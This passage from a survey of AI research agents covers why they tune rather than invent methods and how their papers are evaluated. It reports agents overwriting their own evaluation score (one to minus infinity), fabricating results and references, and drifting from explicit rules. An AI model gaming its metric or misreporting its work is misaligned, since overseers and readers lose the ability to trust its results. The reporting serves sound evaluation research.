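Instructions can also affect how often agents tune instead of changing the method. For a version of the speedrun, *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) uses a prompt under which changing any hyperparameter on its own counts as a wasted attempt. A count of method changes under that prompt would partly measure how well the agent follows instructions. Such a ban doesn't always work, since the weaker models on MLS-Bench still ran disguised hyperparameter searches.

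## Why agents tune, and what leads them to change the method

Since Claude Opus 4.8 behaved so differently from one benchmark to another, the model alone can't determine whether an agent tunes. Tuning may raise scores more than changing the method does. Agents may also consider too few alternatives, or learn from their scores to avoid risky ideas, and sometimes the rules allow little besides tuning. Researchers have tested each of these explanations by changing the agent, its feedback or its task, though mostly in small experiments.

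### Where small edits pay

In May 2026 *FML-bench* compared search strategies while holding almost everything else constant. Six agents, all using GPT-5.4, the same code editor and the same program for running experiments, had 100 steps to improve each of 18 research codebases, with three runs per task. The score is the improvement over the baseline, divided by the difference between the best and worst possible values of the metric.

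The simplest agent, Karpathy's autoresearch, is a greedy hill-climber that keeps only the edits that improve its score, and it averaged 0.192. The AI Scientist v2, which keeps a tree of versions and returns to the most promising ones, averaged 0.193. The other four agents scored between 0.132 and 0.178. Judging by the spread between runs, the top two averages each have a standard error of about 0.01, so those two agents are tied.

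Greedy search favors edits that help immediately, and tuning changes often do. It discards a method change that helps only after a second edit. In the earlier example, a new loss and a higher learning rate raised accuracy only when they were combined. A greedy agent would discard each edit when tried alone, so it would find the combination only by making both at once. A tree search can keep the new loss as a branch and try the higher learning rate on it later.

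The hill-climber ranked first, with 0.349, on the nine tasks where agents could easily improve on the baseline. On the nine harder tasks it scored 0.035, while The AI Scientist v2 scored 0.067 and OpenEvolve, which evolves a population of programs, scored 0.062. The *FML-bench* team then built a seventh agent that starts with a greedy search and explores several branches once its score stalls. It averaged 0.208 over all 18 tasks and had the best score on the harder nine, 0.071.

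This is reasonable evidence that small edits help on some tasks and not on others, but the advantage of broader search is less certain. The team sorted the tasks after the runs, using the agents' results. More than half of the gap between 0.067 and 0.035 comes from a single task, ColoredMNIST, which tests digit recognition with misleading colors. The tree search averaged 0.245 on that task, with a standard deviation of 0.182 across three runs. Without it, the two agents would score 0.045 and 0.031. The seventh agent's overall lead of 0.015 could also easily be due to chance.

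Only on the easy tasks did agents that improved early tend to finish with higher scores. The correlation between the step of the first improvement and the final score was −0.44 on the easy tasks and 0.02 on the hard ones. Early gains are therefore a poor predictor of the final score on hard tasks, which are the kind a designer of a method-discovery benchmark would choose.

A doctoral student also labeled 1,620 edits, five from each run. Most of each agent's edits were "algorithmic", but that category includes learning-rate schedules as well as losses and update rules, so their share can't be compared directly with the 46.4% of submissions that changed the method in AI4AI-Bench. The hill-climber was one of the two agents that came closest to only tuning training recipes. The type of edit alone did not predict the score.

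### Whether agents search too narrowly

The best controlled evidence on variety comes from Kaggle tasks. Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025), in *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*, analyzed about 11,000 runs on MLE-bench, using six models. They looked at the model architectures that an agent planned to use in its first few ideas, and measured their variety by the Shannon entropy:

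H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of ideas that use architecture i. An agent that always proposed the same architecture would have an entropy of 0 bits, and one that divided its ideas equally among four would have 2 bits. Agents with more variety won more medals. The three stronger models averaged 3.5 different architectures in their first five ideas, compared with 2.8 for the other three.

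Stronger models may have more varied ideas without the variety being why they win, so the team also changed the variety directly. They ran DeepSeek-R1 in two harnesses, one greedy and one using tree search, on 22 tasks with ten seeds each. The normal prompt asked for different ideas of increasing complexity, while the altered prompt asked for ideas similar to the earlier ones. The altered prompt raised the share of tasks with at most two architectures from 40% to 70%. The share of attempts that won a medal fell by 6.9 percentage points in the greedy harness and by 8.4 in the tree-search harness.

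Roughly half of that drop came from two tasks about rewriting text in a standard form. The agents with less variety kept trying to use the same language model, T5, and running out of time. The ordinary agents sometimes failed with T5 too, but they had other ideas to try. Variety therefore helped partly because an agent that could not implement one idea could turn to another, which matters less as agents get better at programming.

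The experiment made agents try a narrower range of approaches than usual, so it doesn't show that a broader range would help. Variety in architectures is also different from variety in training methods, since an agent could train five architectures with the same loss.

Other evidence that variety helps has weakened. In February 2026, an eight-task version of *FML-bench* reported that agents with more varied code did better on several tasks. In the 18-task version, the same measure of code variety had a correlation of only 0.09 with the final score, which is not statistically significant, and the number of distinct solution families had a correlation of 0.01.

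Chen, Wen and Kirchner tried to broaden the search in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), work done in an Anthropic fellowship program. Teams of five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train bad behavior out of small language models. In one experiment, the behavior was complying with disguised harmful requests. Seven teams received five different ideas from human researchers, one for each agent. Another seven shared a single human idea, and seven more received none.

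The five different ideas broadened the search at first, to 1.9 bits compared with 1.5 for a shared idea. This difference disappeared after about 20 methods, and in the second half of the runs all three groups were near 0.4 bits out of a possible 3. The groups had similar scores, with the unguided teams slightly ahead. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues had also found, with much weaker models, that extra ideas from people or another AI system did not consistently help. A shortage of starting ideas is therefore unlikely to be the main reason agents settle on one approach.

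### What the scores reward

Training an agent on its own results can make it propose safer ideas. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* tested two ways of learning from results, evolutionary search and reinforcement learning, on two problems. The problems were improving GRPO training for a small math model and speeding up NanoGPT training. A program turned each written idea into code, ran it and returned the score.

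The evolutionary search changes only the language model's prompt, not its weights. In each round, the model generates some ideas from a prompt containing earlier ideas that beat the baseline, with instructions to produce variants that combine their strengths. It generates the rest from a prompt containing a random sample of earlier ideas, with instructions to produce something completely different. Variants make up half of the ideas at first and a larger share in later rounds.

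Within ten rounds, this search raised accuracy on the math task to 69.4%, from 48.0% with the supplied GRPO code. The best student in a Stanford class with the same assignment reached 68.8%. On NanoGPT, the search cut training time from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, compared with a human record of about 2.1 minutes.

In the other experiment, reinforcement learning changed the weights of Qwen3-30B, a smaller model, so that it would propose high-scoring ideas more often. An idea that failed to run scored zero. On the math task, the average score rose from 25.3% to 34.3% over 40 rounds, but the best score in each round did not improve. On NanoGPT, two simple changes accounted for 51 of the first 128 ideas and 119 of 128 after 68 rounds. One change replaced one kind of normalization with another, and the other averaged the weights of recent checkpoints.

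Training on the average score can make risky ideas rarer even when trying several of them would produce a better result. Suppose a safe idea always reaches 50%, while a risky one reaches 70% a quarter of the time and otherwise crashes and scores 0. The risky idea averages 17.5%, so training makes it rarer. But a researcher who tried 20 such ideas and kept the best would almost certainly get 70%, since the chance that all 20 crash is 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. Evolutionary search is closer to the researcher's approach because it builds on successes and loses little when an idea fails.

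The two results do not show which method is better. The figures of 69.4% and 48.0% compare evolutionary search with the supplied code, not with reinforcement learning, and the search used the much stronger Claude 4.5 models and GPT-5. Reinforcement learning favored ideas that were easy to implement and rarely failed, not tuning specifically. One such idea, replacing the normalization, changes the architecture.

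How often agents tuned also depended on the model. During evolutionary search on the math task, 41.1% of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's ideas were hyperparameter changes, compared with 5.0% of GPT-5's and 3.7% of Claude 4.5 Opus's. All three had the same task, so feedback and rules can't fully explain why one tuned so much more. In AI4AI-Bench, agents with more reasoning effort also changed the method more often.

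Some agents tend to propose safe ideas even before they see any scores. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) compared ideas from different systems without using experiments to improve them. Systems built to carry a project from idea to finished paper had the most feasible ideas. One of them, The AI Scientist, also had the least original ideas when it used GPT-5.4. An agent that built its proposals by editing a graph of concepts from earlier papers had more original methods, so how an agent generates ideas affects their originality even without feedback.

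### When the metric never improves

*research loops and self-improvement* (2026), a solo project from May and June, changed the feedback the agents received. Three OpenAI models worked on a small language model in five-minute experiments, in the style of Karpathy's autoresearch. Each OpenAI model had ten runs of about four hours each.

With a working metric, GPT-5.3 Codex mostly tuned learning rates and did worse than a program that chose hyperparameters at random. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark also proposed structural changes, and their losses fell steadily. The most effective change was making the model deeper, which still counts as tuning here because it only adds capacity.

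The evaluation code was then altered to return the same number after every experiment. Since adjusting the learning rate could no longer improve the score, all three models tried changes to the architecture and to training speed that they had rarely tried before. But GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.3 Codex also began to overwrite the reported score, and GPT-5.5 eventually set it to minus infinity.

In a third version, the evaluation returned a fixed number plus random noise, and the agents behaved much as they had with a working metric. None realized that the metric was broken. An agent still sees apparent progress in this case, because each new experiment has some chance of beating all the earlier ones. In 40 experiments, it would improve on its best result about three times by luck alone (½ + ⅓ + … + 1/40 ≈ 3.3).

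Together, these results suggest that occasional small gains keep agents tuning, even when the gains are only noise. The evidence is thin because Codex Spark had only three runs with the constant metric, and the project counted how many runs included each kind of change at least once rather than measuring how much time agents spent on each.

### When the agent has to choose a loss

In Chen and colleagues' main experiments, agents had no ready-made training procedure to tune. Each agent received a small language model with a known fault, such as sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief), and had to write a program that trained the fault out in about 30 minutes on one GPU. The agent could choose any loss and build its own data, but it could not use benchmark data, generate data with a larger model, or train the small model to imitate answers from the agent or any stronger model (distillation).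 A second copy of Claude Opus 4.8 read the code and rejected methods that broke these rules.

Each team of five agents worked for up to 48 hours on one of ten faults. The score combined three to five benchmarks using a geometric mean, so a method that failed to improve one of them scored zero. Before training, the agent had to write a short paper describing its loss, data and reasons, and it could not change the paper after seeing the result.

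The agents proposed 1,601 methods. For each of the ten faults, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. It also beat the best human idea on all seven faults for which researchers had submitted one. That comparison favors the agents, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result is the best of about 150 scored methods. Anthropic sells the model that the agents used.

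Under these rules an agent can't begin by tuning, because it has no training run until it has chosen a loss. The methods were mostly variations on published ones. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own answers with the sycophancy removed. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimization, which trains a model to favor one answer over another. On two faults, the agents switched losses, moving from supervised fine-tuning (imitating example answers) to preference optimization once it worked better.

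#### Restricting the loss

To find out whether the loss or the data mattered more, Chen and colleagues repeated the sycophancy experiment with different restrictions. Each run had at least 150 proposals.

| What the agents could use | Gap to a perfect score closed by the best method |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, with data they built themselves | 4.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, with unaltered public data | 6.0% |
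| Supervised fine-tuning plus a KL term, with data they built themselves | 18.7% |
| Any method within the original rules | 26.4% |

The KL term trains the model to match the token probabilities of a better-behaved version of itself, much as SDPO does. Once the rules allowed the KL term, 127 of the 151 methods that preserved the model's general abilities (84%) used it. Agents limited to supervised fine-tuning could still tune the settings and rewrite the data, but they closed less than a quarter of the gap that unrestricted agents closed.

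This is the clearest case of agents changing the loss because that was how to improve the results. It covers only one fault in one small model, with one run for each set of rules. Still, it contrasts with METR's experiment, where Claude Opus 4.8 mostly tuned a training script that people had been improving for almost two years.

#### Reading, sharing and novelty

Chen and colleagues also removed parts of the harness on the sycophancy task. Without the forum where agents read each other's results, the best method closed 17.1% of the gap instead of 23.3%. Without an initial literature review, it closed 20.7% instead of 29.4%. Removing internet access had no detectable effect. Each result again comes from a single run, and the two unaltered runs (23.3% and 29.4%) differ by about as much as the runs with and without the forum. The tests did not measure how often agents changed the method.

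In two further runs, an agent could train a method only if a language model with web access rated it surprising enough. This raised the winning method's novelty rating from 39 to 64 out of 100 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking, compared with averages of 36 and 41 for the human ideas. The filtered runs scored at least as well as the ordinary ones on the benchmarks. But in simulated conversations, the new method for power seeking was much safer than the one from the ordinary run, while the new method for sycophancy was worse than its ordinary counterpart and barely improved on the untrained model.

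Prime Intellect's novelty-only phase, by contrast, produced no improvement on the speedrun. The starting points may explain the difference, since a new idea could improve an untrained model far more than it could improve a heavily optimized recipe. AI systems found new algorithms and proved long-open conjectures in 2026, so a general inability to find anything new does not explain the shortage of new training methods.

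### How well language models tune

Agents that spend most of their time tuning are not necessarily good at it. In the March 2026 comparison by Ferreira and colleagues, the standard search programs TPE and CMA-ES beat every method that relied on a language model alone to choose values for the same 14 hyperparameters. The language models failed in two quite different ways:

| Method | Trials that ran out of GPU memory | Average spread of settings | Best score (lower is better) |
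|---|---|---|---|
| TPE | 11% | 0.196 | 0.9768 |
| CMA-ES | 16% | 0.158 | 0.9785 |
| LLAMBO with Qwen3.5-27B | 48% | 0.252 | 0.9862 |
| Random search | 56% | 0.273 | 0.9873 |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | 1% | 0.035 | 0.9904 |

The spread is the standard deviation of each hyperparameter across trials, with its range scaled to 1. LLAMBO, which uses a language model to predict which settings will work, ran out of memory almost as often as random search, even though it had a record of every earlier crash. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that language models of this size struggle to keep track of a search. TPE and CMA-ES avoid the problem because they update an explicit numerical summary after each trial.

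The plain agent in the last row rarely crashed, but it stayed close to its starting settings and finished behind random search. An agent that makes only small, safe adjustments can therefore be bad at tuning as well as at inventing new methods.

These results may be weak evidence about the best current agents. Ferreira and colleagues switched off Qwen's extended reasoning and gave the models no tools. They tested Claude Opus 4.6 on its own only when it could edit the whole training file. In August, Prime Intellect's stronger agents measured the noise and retested borderline results. AgentHPOBench, where agents may change only hyperparameters, would be a suitable benchmark for repeating the comparison with newer models.

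#### A search program with a language model

The hybrid that gave Ferreira and colleagues their best result is called Centaur. It works as follows:

1. CMA-ES proposes settings for the next trial.
2. In about 30% of trials, a language model sees the proposal, along with the mean, step size and covariance matrix of CMA-ES, the five best settings so far and the last 20 trials. It may replace the proposal.
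3. The program runs the trial, and CMA-ES learns from the result regardless of where the settings came from.

With Qwen3.5-27B, Centaur averaged 0.9763, clearly better than CMA-ES alone but level with TPE. With Opus 4.6, it reached 0.9739. The language model contributed general knowledge that CMA-ES lacks. In one trial, CMA-ES proposed a batch size of 61 and full attention in every layer. The language model changed the batch size to 64, which suits GPU hardware better, and replaced full attention with short attention windows, which use less memory, and the trial set a new best score.

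With Qwen3.5-27B, raising the language model's share of the trials to half improved the score slightly to 0.9746, but raising it to 80% worsened the score to 0.9902. In one run at the normal setting, the language model proposed 32% of the trials but only 25% of the new bests, so its proposals were individually no better than those of CMA-ES. The main benefit may be consistency, since the standard deviation between seeds fell from 0.0036 to 0.0005, but three seeds give only a rough estimate.

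A coding agent could divide the work the same way, writing the new loss itself and leaving the search for its settings to CMA-ES. Ferreira and colleagues suggest this combination but did not test it.

### Why a new method needs tuning

A ban on tuning would probably make agents worse at finding new methods, because a new method often needs different settings from the old one. Suppose the final loss of any method rises as the learning rate η moves away from its best value, according to:

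L(η) = L_min + c·(ln(η/η_best))²

A new method has an L_min that is lower by d, but its best learning rate is k times the old one. If the agent tests it at the old rate, the new method looks worse whenever:

c·(ln k)² > d

For example, suppose c = 0.02, d = 0.005 and k = 2. The penalty for using the wrong learning rate is 0.02 × 0.48 = 0.0096, so a method that is better by 0.005 appears worse by 0.0046. Running more seeds would only make the agent more certain of the wrong answer. Testing half and double the old rate would reveal the improvement.

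Tuning the baseline first makes the comparison even less fair, since the old method then runs at its best settings and the new one runs at settings chosen for the old one. But fair tests take more runs. With 12 runs, an agent can test 12 ideas at the old learning rate or four ideas at three learning rates each. If it tests four, two-thirds of the runs in its log will look like tuning.

In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Claude 4.5 Sonnet reached the winning recipe on the math task by tuning around a simpler loss, which fits this account. The SOAP optimizer fits it too, since Prime Intellect's agents may have dropped it too early. Nobody has measured how often agents reject a good method this way. A benchmark designer could measure it by giving agents a method known to work, but with settings that suit the old method, and counting how many agents discard it.

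### Telling the explanations apart

A designer can test the explanations by assigning runs at random to two versions of a task that differ in one respect:

| Possible reason for tuning | What to vary | Expected result if the reason is right |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning pays better | Start from an untuned or a thoroughly tuned baseline | More method changes with the tuned baseline |
| The agent considers too few options | Ask for one plan or five different plans before the first experiment | More method changes with five plans, including late in the run |
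| Scores discourage risky ideas | Show the score after every run, or only after an idea has had several runs | More method changes with delayed scores |
| New methods are hard to implement | Supply working code for one loss or for several | More method changes with several |
| The budget is too short | Allow 4 or 24 hours | More method changes with 24 hours |

The designer should also repeat the test with several models, because Sonnet and Opus behaved so differently on the same math task. Changing the instructions is less informative, since the result partly measures how well an agent follows them.

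Such experiments need more runs than most of the existing ones had. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share of method changes from 40% to 60%, at the usual 5% significance level, a designer needs about 95 runs of each version. The designer can save compute by classifying the submitted code without running the final training. With AI4AI-Bench's four hours of exploration, 95 runs take 380 GPU-hours, compared with up to 1,520 if each submission also trains for 12 hours.

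The same 190 runs can test two explanations at once if half of the runs with each baseline receive delayed scores and the other half receive immediate ones. Every run then contributes to both comparisons. The two factors might also interact. For example, delayed scores might help only when the baseline is already tuned. Detecting an interaction of the same size would take about four times as many runs.

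## Judging research that no single number captures

In most research, choosing the metric is part of the work, but in almost every experiment described so far, someone other than the agent chose it. Suppose a model makes predictions from tables, such as medical records, and a researcher wants it to warn users when new records no longer resemble the ones it learned from. The researcher has to decide which kinds of change matter and which data would make a convincing test. If the first six warning signals fail, they have to judge whether no such signal exists or the tests were too weak, and then report honestly how limited their search was.

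A score on a hidden test does not directly measure an agent's research decisions. An agent can score well on a question that was not worth asking, and a careful experiment with a negative result may score nothing even if it saves other researchers months of work. To judge such work, benchmark designers have used experts, language models as reviewers, and tests that isolate one kind of decision.

### When authors grade an agent's answer to their own question

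Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, introduced shadow evaluation. They give an agent the main question of a good paper that is not yet public. That paper's authors then grade the agent's paper as if reviewing it for a conference. The agent can't find the answer online, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

The team, led from Princeton, used two submissions to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference. One was about the structure and control of personas, the characters a language model can adopt. The other, called TabPFN after a model for tables, was about the warning signal described above. The authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches.

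Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source harness, and had six days, $3,000 of model use, GPUs for experiments and full web access. It could also ask several AI tools to review its drafts, including a copy of Claude Opus 4.8 that saw only the finished PDF.

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
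| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 (reject) | 1 of 6 (strong reject) |

The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, apart from one bug in OpenClaw that the team fixed by hand. The authors also found the initial hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. The trouble began when those hypotheses failed. From the logs, Kirgis and colleagues identified five kinds of failure:

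1. **Poor judgment of what a publishable paper needs.** Both agents relied heavily on synthetic or hand-picked data and presented weak negative results as substantial findings.
2. **Uncreative responses to criticism.** When reviews found a basic flaw, the agents added caveats or narrowed their claims instead of redesigning the experiment.
3. **Failure to start again.** The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours. With more than 100 hours left, it never tried a fundamentally different one, and argued that no such detector could exist.
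4. **Poor awareness of resources.** Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.
5. **Instruction drift.** The agents gradually stopped following explicit rules. Both papers exceeded the page limit, which alone would have disqualified them.

The Personas agent shows how early a project can go wrong. It planned 42 hours of exploration and three methods, but settled on one method after five hours because its first results looked positive. David Africa, one of the authors who graded that paper, noted that each time the agent gave up an idea, it turned to more limited and duller ones.

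#### How far two papers go

Two failures are weak evidence of how often agents succeed. An agent that wrote an acceptable paper half the time would fail both attempts one time in four. Human researchers are often rejected too, since ICLR, another leading conference, accepts only about a third of its submissions. The low scores and detailed logs are better evidence than the two rejections alone.

The harness might have been the cause, so the team repeated the TabPFN experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. This agent found a real data set with shifted data, an improvement on the synthetic ones. But it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying hypotheses, and had little left to test its candidate solution properly. Its paper also made no new contribution. The agents budgeted poorly in both harnesses, although one spent too little and the other too quickly.

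Six days is also much less time than the authors spent on their papers. Kirgis and colleagues reply that each agent had to answer only one question from its paper and that the Opus agents left resources unused. That is a good reply for those runs, but it doesn't show what a person could have done in six days. A better control would give researchers who had not seen the paper the same question, time and computing budget, and have the authors grade their attempts too.

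The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Prejudice alone is unlikely to explain their objections, because the agents' own AI reviewers raised many of the same ones. But those reviewers never saw a good paper in this experiment, so they may reject every paper.

The core team discloses that some of its members are known for arguing that runaway self-improvement in AI is unlikely to happen soon. To limit the effect of this view, the team collected predictions from 12 coauthors before sharing any results. The median coauthor gave the agents a 30% chance of at least a weak acceptance. Nine of the 11 who answered another question expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix, which turned out to be too pessimistic. Coauthors still disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or just persisted with their first approach.

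The task may also have pushed the agents towards weak negative papers, because it required a paper and did not let them report that they had no adequate answer. Stronger models have come out since, and the team could not test Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. The results are best read as a detailed account of how agents from mid-2026 failed, not as an estimate of how often current agents fail.

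### Language models as reviewers

Experts need days to grade a single paper this way. Ordinary peer review is quicker but noisy. Kirgis and colleagues recount that NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers in 2014 and repeated the experiment in 2021. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can exploit that noise by submitting many papers and reporting only the accepted ones. If each paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 20 has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted (1 − 0.9²⁰).

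A language model can review far more papers than people can. *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) contains 201 tasks based on workshop topics from three AI conferences. For each task, an agent must develop an idea, write a proposal, run experiments and write a paper. Two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then score the result separately against a rubric (a written list of criteria), and the benchmark averages their scores. They rate a finished paper on clarity, novelty, soundness and significance, and also give it an overall score.

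To check the judge, Chen, Xiong and colleagues asked ten experienced reviewers to assess the same work. The judge agreed with a human reviewer about as well as two human reviewers agreed with each other. This result is useful, but matching human agreement is a low standard if the reviewers often disagree. Averaging several reviewers' scores would give a more reliable measure of quality to compare the judge with.

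The judge also barely distinguished between models at the idea stage. Ministral-8B, a small model, got an overall score of 7.68, and the best of the six models got 8.11. The ideas may have been similar in quality, but a judge that rates every fluent proposal highly would also produce scores this close together.

The larger problem was that the coding agent produced fabricated or invalid results in about 80% of cases, often after its program had failed to run. The rubric for the experiment stage includes the execution log, so the judge may notice. The rubric for finished papers, however, does not separately score whether the paper matches the record of the run. A person or model that reads only a well-written paper can easily miss an invented number.

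Novelty is also hard to judge from a text. In Zhang and colleagues' study of conference competitions, a language model scored agents' methods for innovation, and its scores did not match how well the methods performed. The mismatch may not be an error, since a method's novelty doesn't determine whether it works, but neither score can replace the other.

### Checking the paper against the code

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a reviewer misses by reading only the manuscript. Its system, ResearchArena, assigns an ordinary coding agent a field of computer science, and the agent chooses a question, runs experiments and writes a paper. Three agents each made three attempts in each of 13 fields, producing 117 papers for about $9 each.

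Every paper went through three kinds of review:

- The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an automated tool, read only the manuscript.
- The three agents each reviewed it with access to the code, data and logs, which they could read but not change. They also looked up the references online.
- Two of the human researchers checked whether the reported numbers matched the saved results and whether the cited works existed.

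The agents looked good when scored by the manuscript-only tool. Claude Code's papers, written with Opus 4.6, averaged 5.45, between the averages for human papers that ICLR 2025 had rejected (5.34) and accepted (5.59). But those two averages are so close that the scores hardly separate accepted papers from rejected ones. If the scores are normally distributed with the published spreads, a random accepted paper outscores a random rejected one only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

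Zhang, Wang and colleagues compare the tool's gap of 0.25 points with a gap of 1.52 in the human reviewers' scores. This comparison is unfair to the tool because the conference used the human scores to decide which papers to accept. Conference decisions are also noisy, so even an excellent judge would not reproduce them perfectly.

The tool's written verdicts are not much better than its scores. Judging by the text of its reviews, it would have accepted 76% of the accepted papers and 52% of the rejected ones. With an overall acceptance rate of 32%, the chance that a paper it liked was one that ICLR accepted is:

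(0.32 × 0.76) / (0.32 × 0.76 + 0.68 × 0.52) = 0.41

The tool's approval therefore raises the probability from 32% to only 41%. Its verdicts also contradict the scores. It would have accepted 41% of Claude Code's papers and 52% of the human papers that the conference had rejected, although Claude Code's papers had the higher average score.

Scores fell when the reviewers could inspect the work, by 0.85 points for Claude Code, 0.42 for Codex and 0.86 for Kimi Code. The inspecting reviewers were different models with a different rubric, so access to the files may not explain the whole drop. Running the same reviewer with and without the files would settle that. The human checks, however, found plenty that a manuscript alone would hide:

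| Agent | Papers whose results did not match the files | Papers with fabricated references |
|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 5% | 8% |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 31% | 36% |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 77% | 72% |

Codex was the most honest but often ran experiments too small to support a conclusion. Matching the files is therefore necessary but not enough to make a paper good research. Zhang, Wang and colleagues judged none of the 117 papers good enough for a top conference.

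The problem persisted in models newer than these, which date from early 2026. *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, October 2026) reported on nine frontier agents that each wrote 15 follow-up papers to work by scientists at US national laboratories. The scientists had written down in advance the conditions a good follow-up must meet. None of the 135 papers met all of them, and 114 (84%) failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its records. Owen and Bye also found write-ups in Epoch's test on SDPO that credited mechanisms that did little.

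Kirgis and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant misreporting in their agents' final papers. Subagents invented or misrepresented results five times, but the main agent, which was instructed to check their work, caught each case. This suggests that checking can be built into the harness, though the sample is far too small to show how reliable it is.

### Scoring the choice of experiments

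Another approach is to judge individual decisions instead of a whole paper. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) compares agents' decisions with those in 152 papers that ICLR selected for oral presentation. The agents often failed to reach the key human decisions. But a different decision can be just as good, so similarity to human decisions is a weak measure of quality unless someone also tests the agent's choices.

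Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, test it by running the experiments. They split the work between a Researcher, the model under test, and a Coder, which is always Claude Opus 4.8. The procedure is a loop:

1. The Researcher reads the problem and describes an experiment in words.
2. The Coder writes the program, runs it on one H100 GPU and reports the results, including a validation score.
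3. The Researcher interprets the report and designs the next experiment, until it has used 40 GPU-hours or 120 hours have passed.
4. The benchmark scores the Researcher's chosen submission on a test set whose results it has never seen.

The eight tasks include choosing pretraining data and fine-tuning models. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the details secret so that the tasks don't end up in training data, but this also prevents outsiders from inspecting them. They recruited 24 experts, who worked with the same Coder and limits but without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments. The best expert attempt on each task is the standard for comparison.

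The main result is a compute multiplier. If the expert needs 40 GPU-hours to reach a certain score and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 40/20 = 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the model, because it uses the model's average over six attempts but the best of at least two human attempts. Opus 5.5 cost $282 per run, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

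A multiplier of 2.3 means 2.3 times the efficiency, not a result 2.3 times as good. If every doubling of computing time raises the score by five points, 2.3 times the efficiency is worth log₂ 2.3 = 1.2 doublings, or six points. The multiplier and the score have also grown at different rates. Since December 2025, the best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months, while their final score relative to the expert's has doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of speeding up.

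#### What the submissions contained

Jaffe and Sherburn also had a language model classify 540 of the models' submissions by novelty. "Tuned" submissions followed an existing recipe, "Composed" ones combined published parts, "Modified" ones changed the structure of a part, and "Invented" ones contained a new part. Weaker runs were mostly Tuned, and older models such as o1 typically ran hyperparameter sweeps on their first working solution. Among runs with a multiplier above 0.5, most submissions were Composed.

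None of the agents' submissions was classed as Invented, but neither were any of the experts', which were 20% Tuned, 72% Composed and 8% Modified. With 40 GPU-hours and a clear target, combining known parts may be the sensible approach. The absence of inventions on a task like this is therefore weak evidence that agents are less inventive than people.

The strongest experts measured the variation between runs in their first experiment and later ignored improvements smaller than that variation. This gave people one clear advantage over Claude Fable 5.1, which rarely repeated an experiment with another seed.

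A side experiment also tested judgment by asking models to predict an experiment's score before seeing it. Assuming no change from the previous score gave an error of 0.608 on the study's scale, and random variation alone accounts for at least 0.211. The best models have closed about half of the gap between those two figures. Such predictions take little computing power to collect, and an agent that predicts well can skip experiments whose outcome it already knows.

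#### Why good experimenters still fail at projects

Both studies used Claude Opus 4.8, so newer models alone don't explain the difference. Its multiplier on TasteVal was 0.84, close to the best expert attempt, although the interval runs from 0.45 to 1.78. When it did its own coding, its multiplier was 0.80. Yet the same model wrote the two papers that Kirgis's collaborators rejected.

TasteVal removes most of the decisions that agents got wrong in the shadow evaluations. Agents work on a set problem, and after each experiment a quick, reliable score shows whether the idea worked. In the shadow evaluations, agents had to judge whether a small synthetic data set was enough to reject a hypothesis, and they often judged badly. A TasteVal run also continues until the budget runs out, while the Opus agents in the shadow evaluations could declare their papers finished.

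Mistakes can also do more damage in a paper than on TasteVal, where a bad experiment wastes some computing time but the Researcher can still submit its best earlier result. An unsuitable data set can undermine every experiment in the paper that uses it. If an agent chooses experiments perfectly but recognizes an unsuitable test only one time in ten, at most one in ten of the projects that start with such a test will end in a sound paper.

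### Agents that have to build their own metric

Four of the TasteVal tasks have a version between the two extremes. The Researcher still has a fixed problem, but it has no validation set and doesn't know how the benchmark will compute the final score. On these versions, the multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Claude Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for Opus 4.5. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts did not attempt these versions and might also have done worse on them.

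Both models responded by building their own test sets in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often used public data that matched its guess about the hidden test. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and scores on that data often predicted the final score poorly. A benchmark designer can therefore measure the quality of an agent's own metric by collecting the agent's scores for its submissions and checking how closely their ranking matches the ranking on the hidden test.

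The startup Synthetic Sciences released the FrontierML benchmark in November 2026. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) describes its 25 open machine-learning problems, one of which is to pretrain a language model without backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients. An agent gets 12 hours, H100 GPUs and collections of papers and data sets. It must devise its own experiments and measures of progress and decide how far to trust them. A hidden evaluation then scores the model or method it submits.

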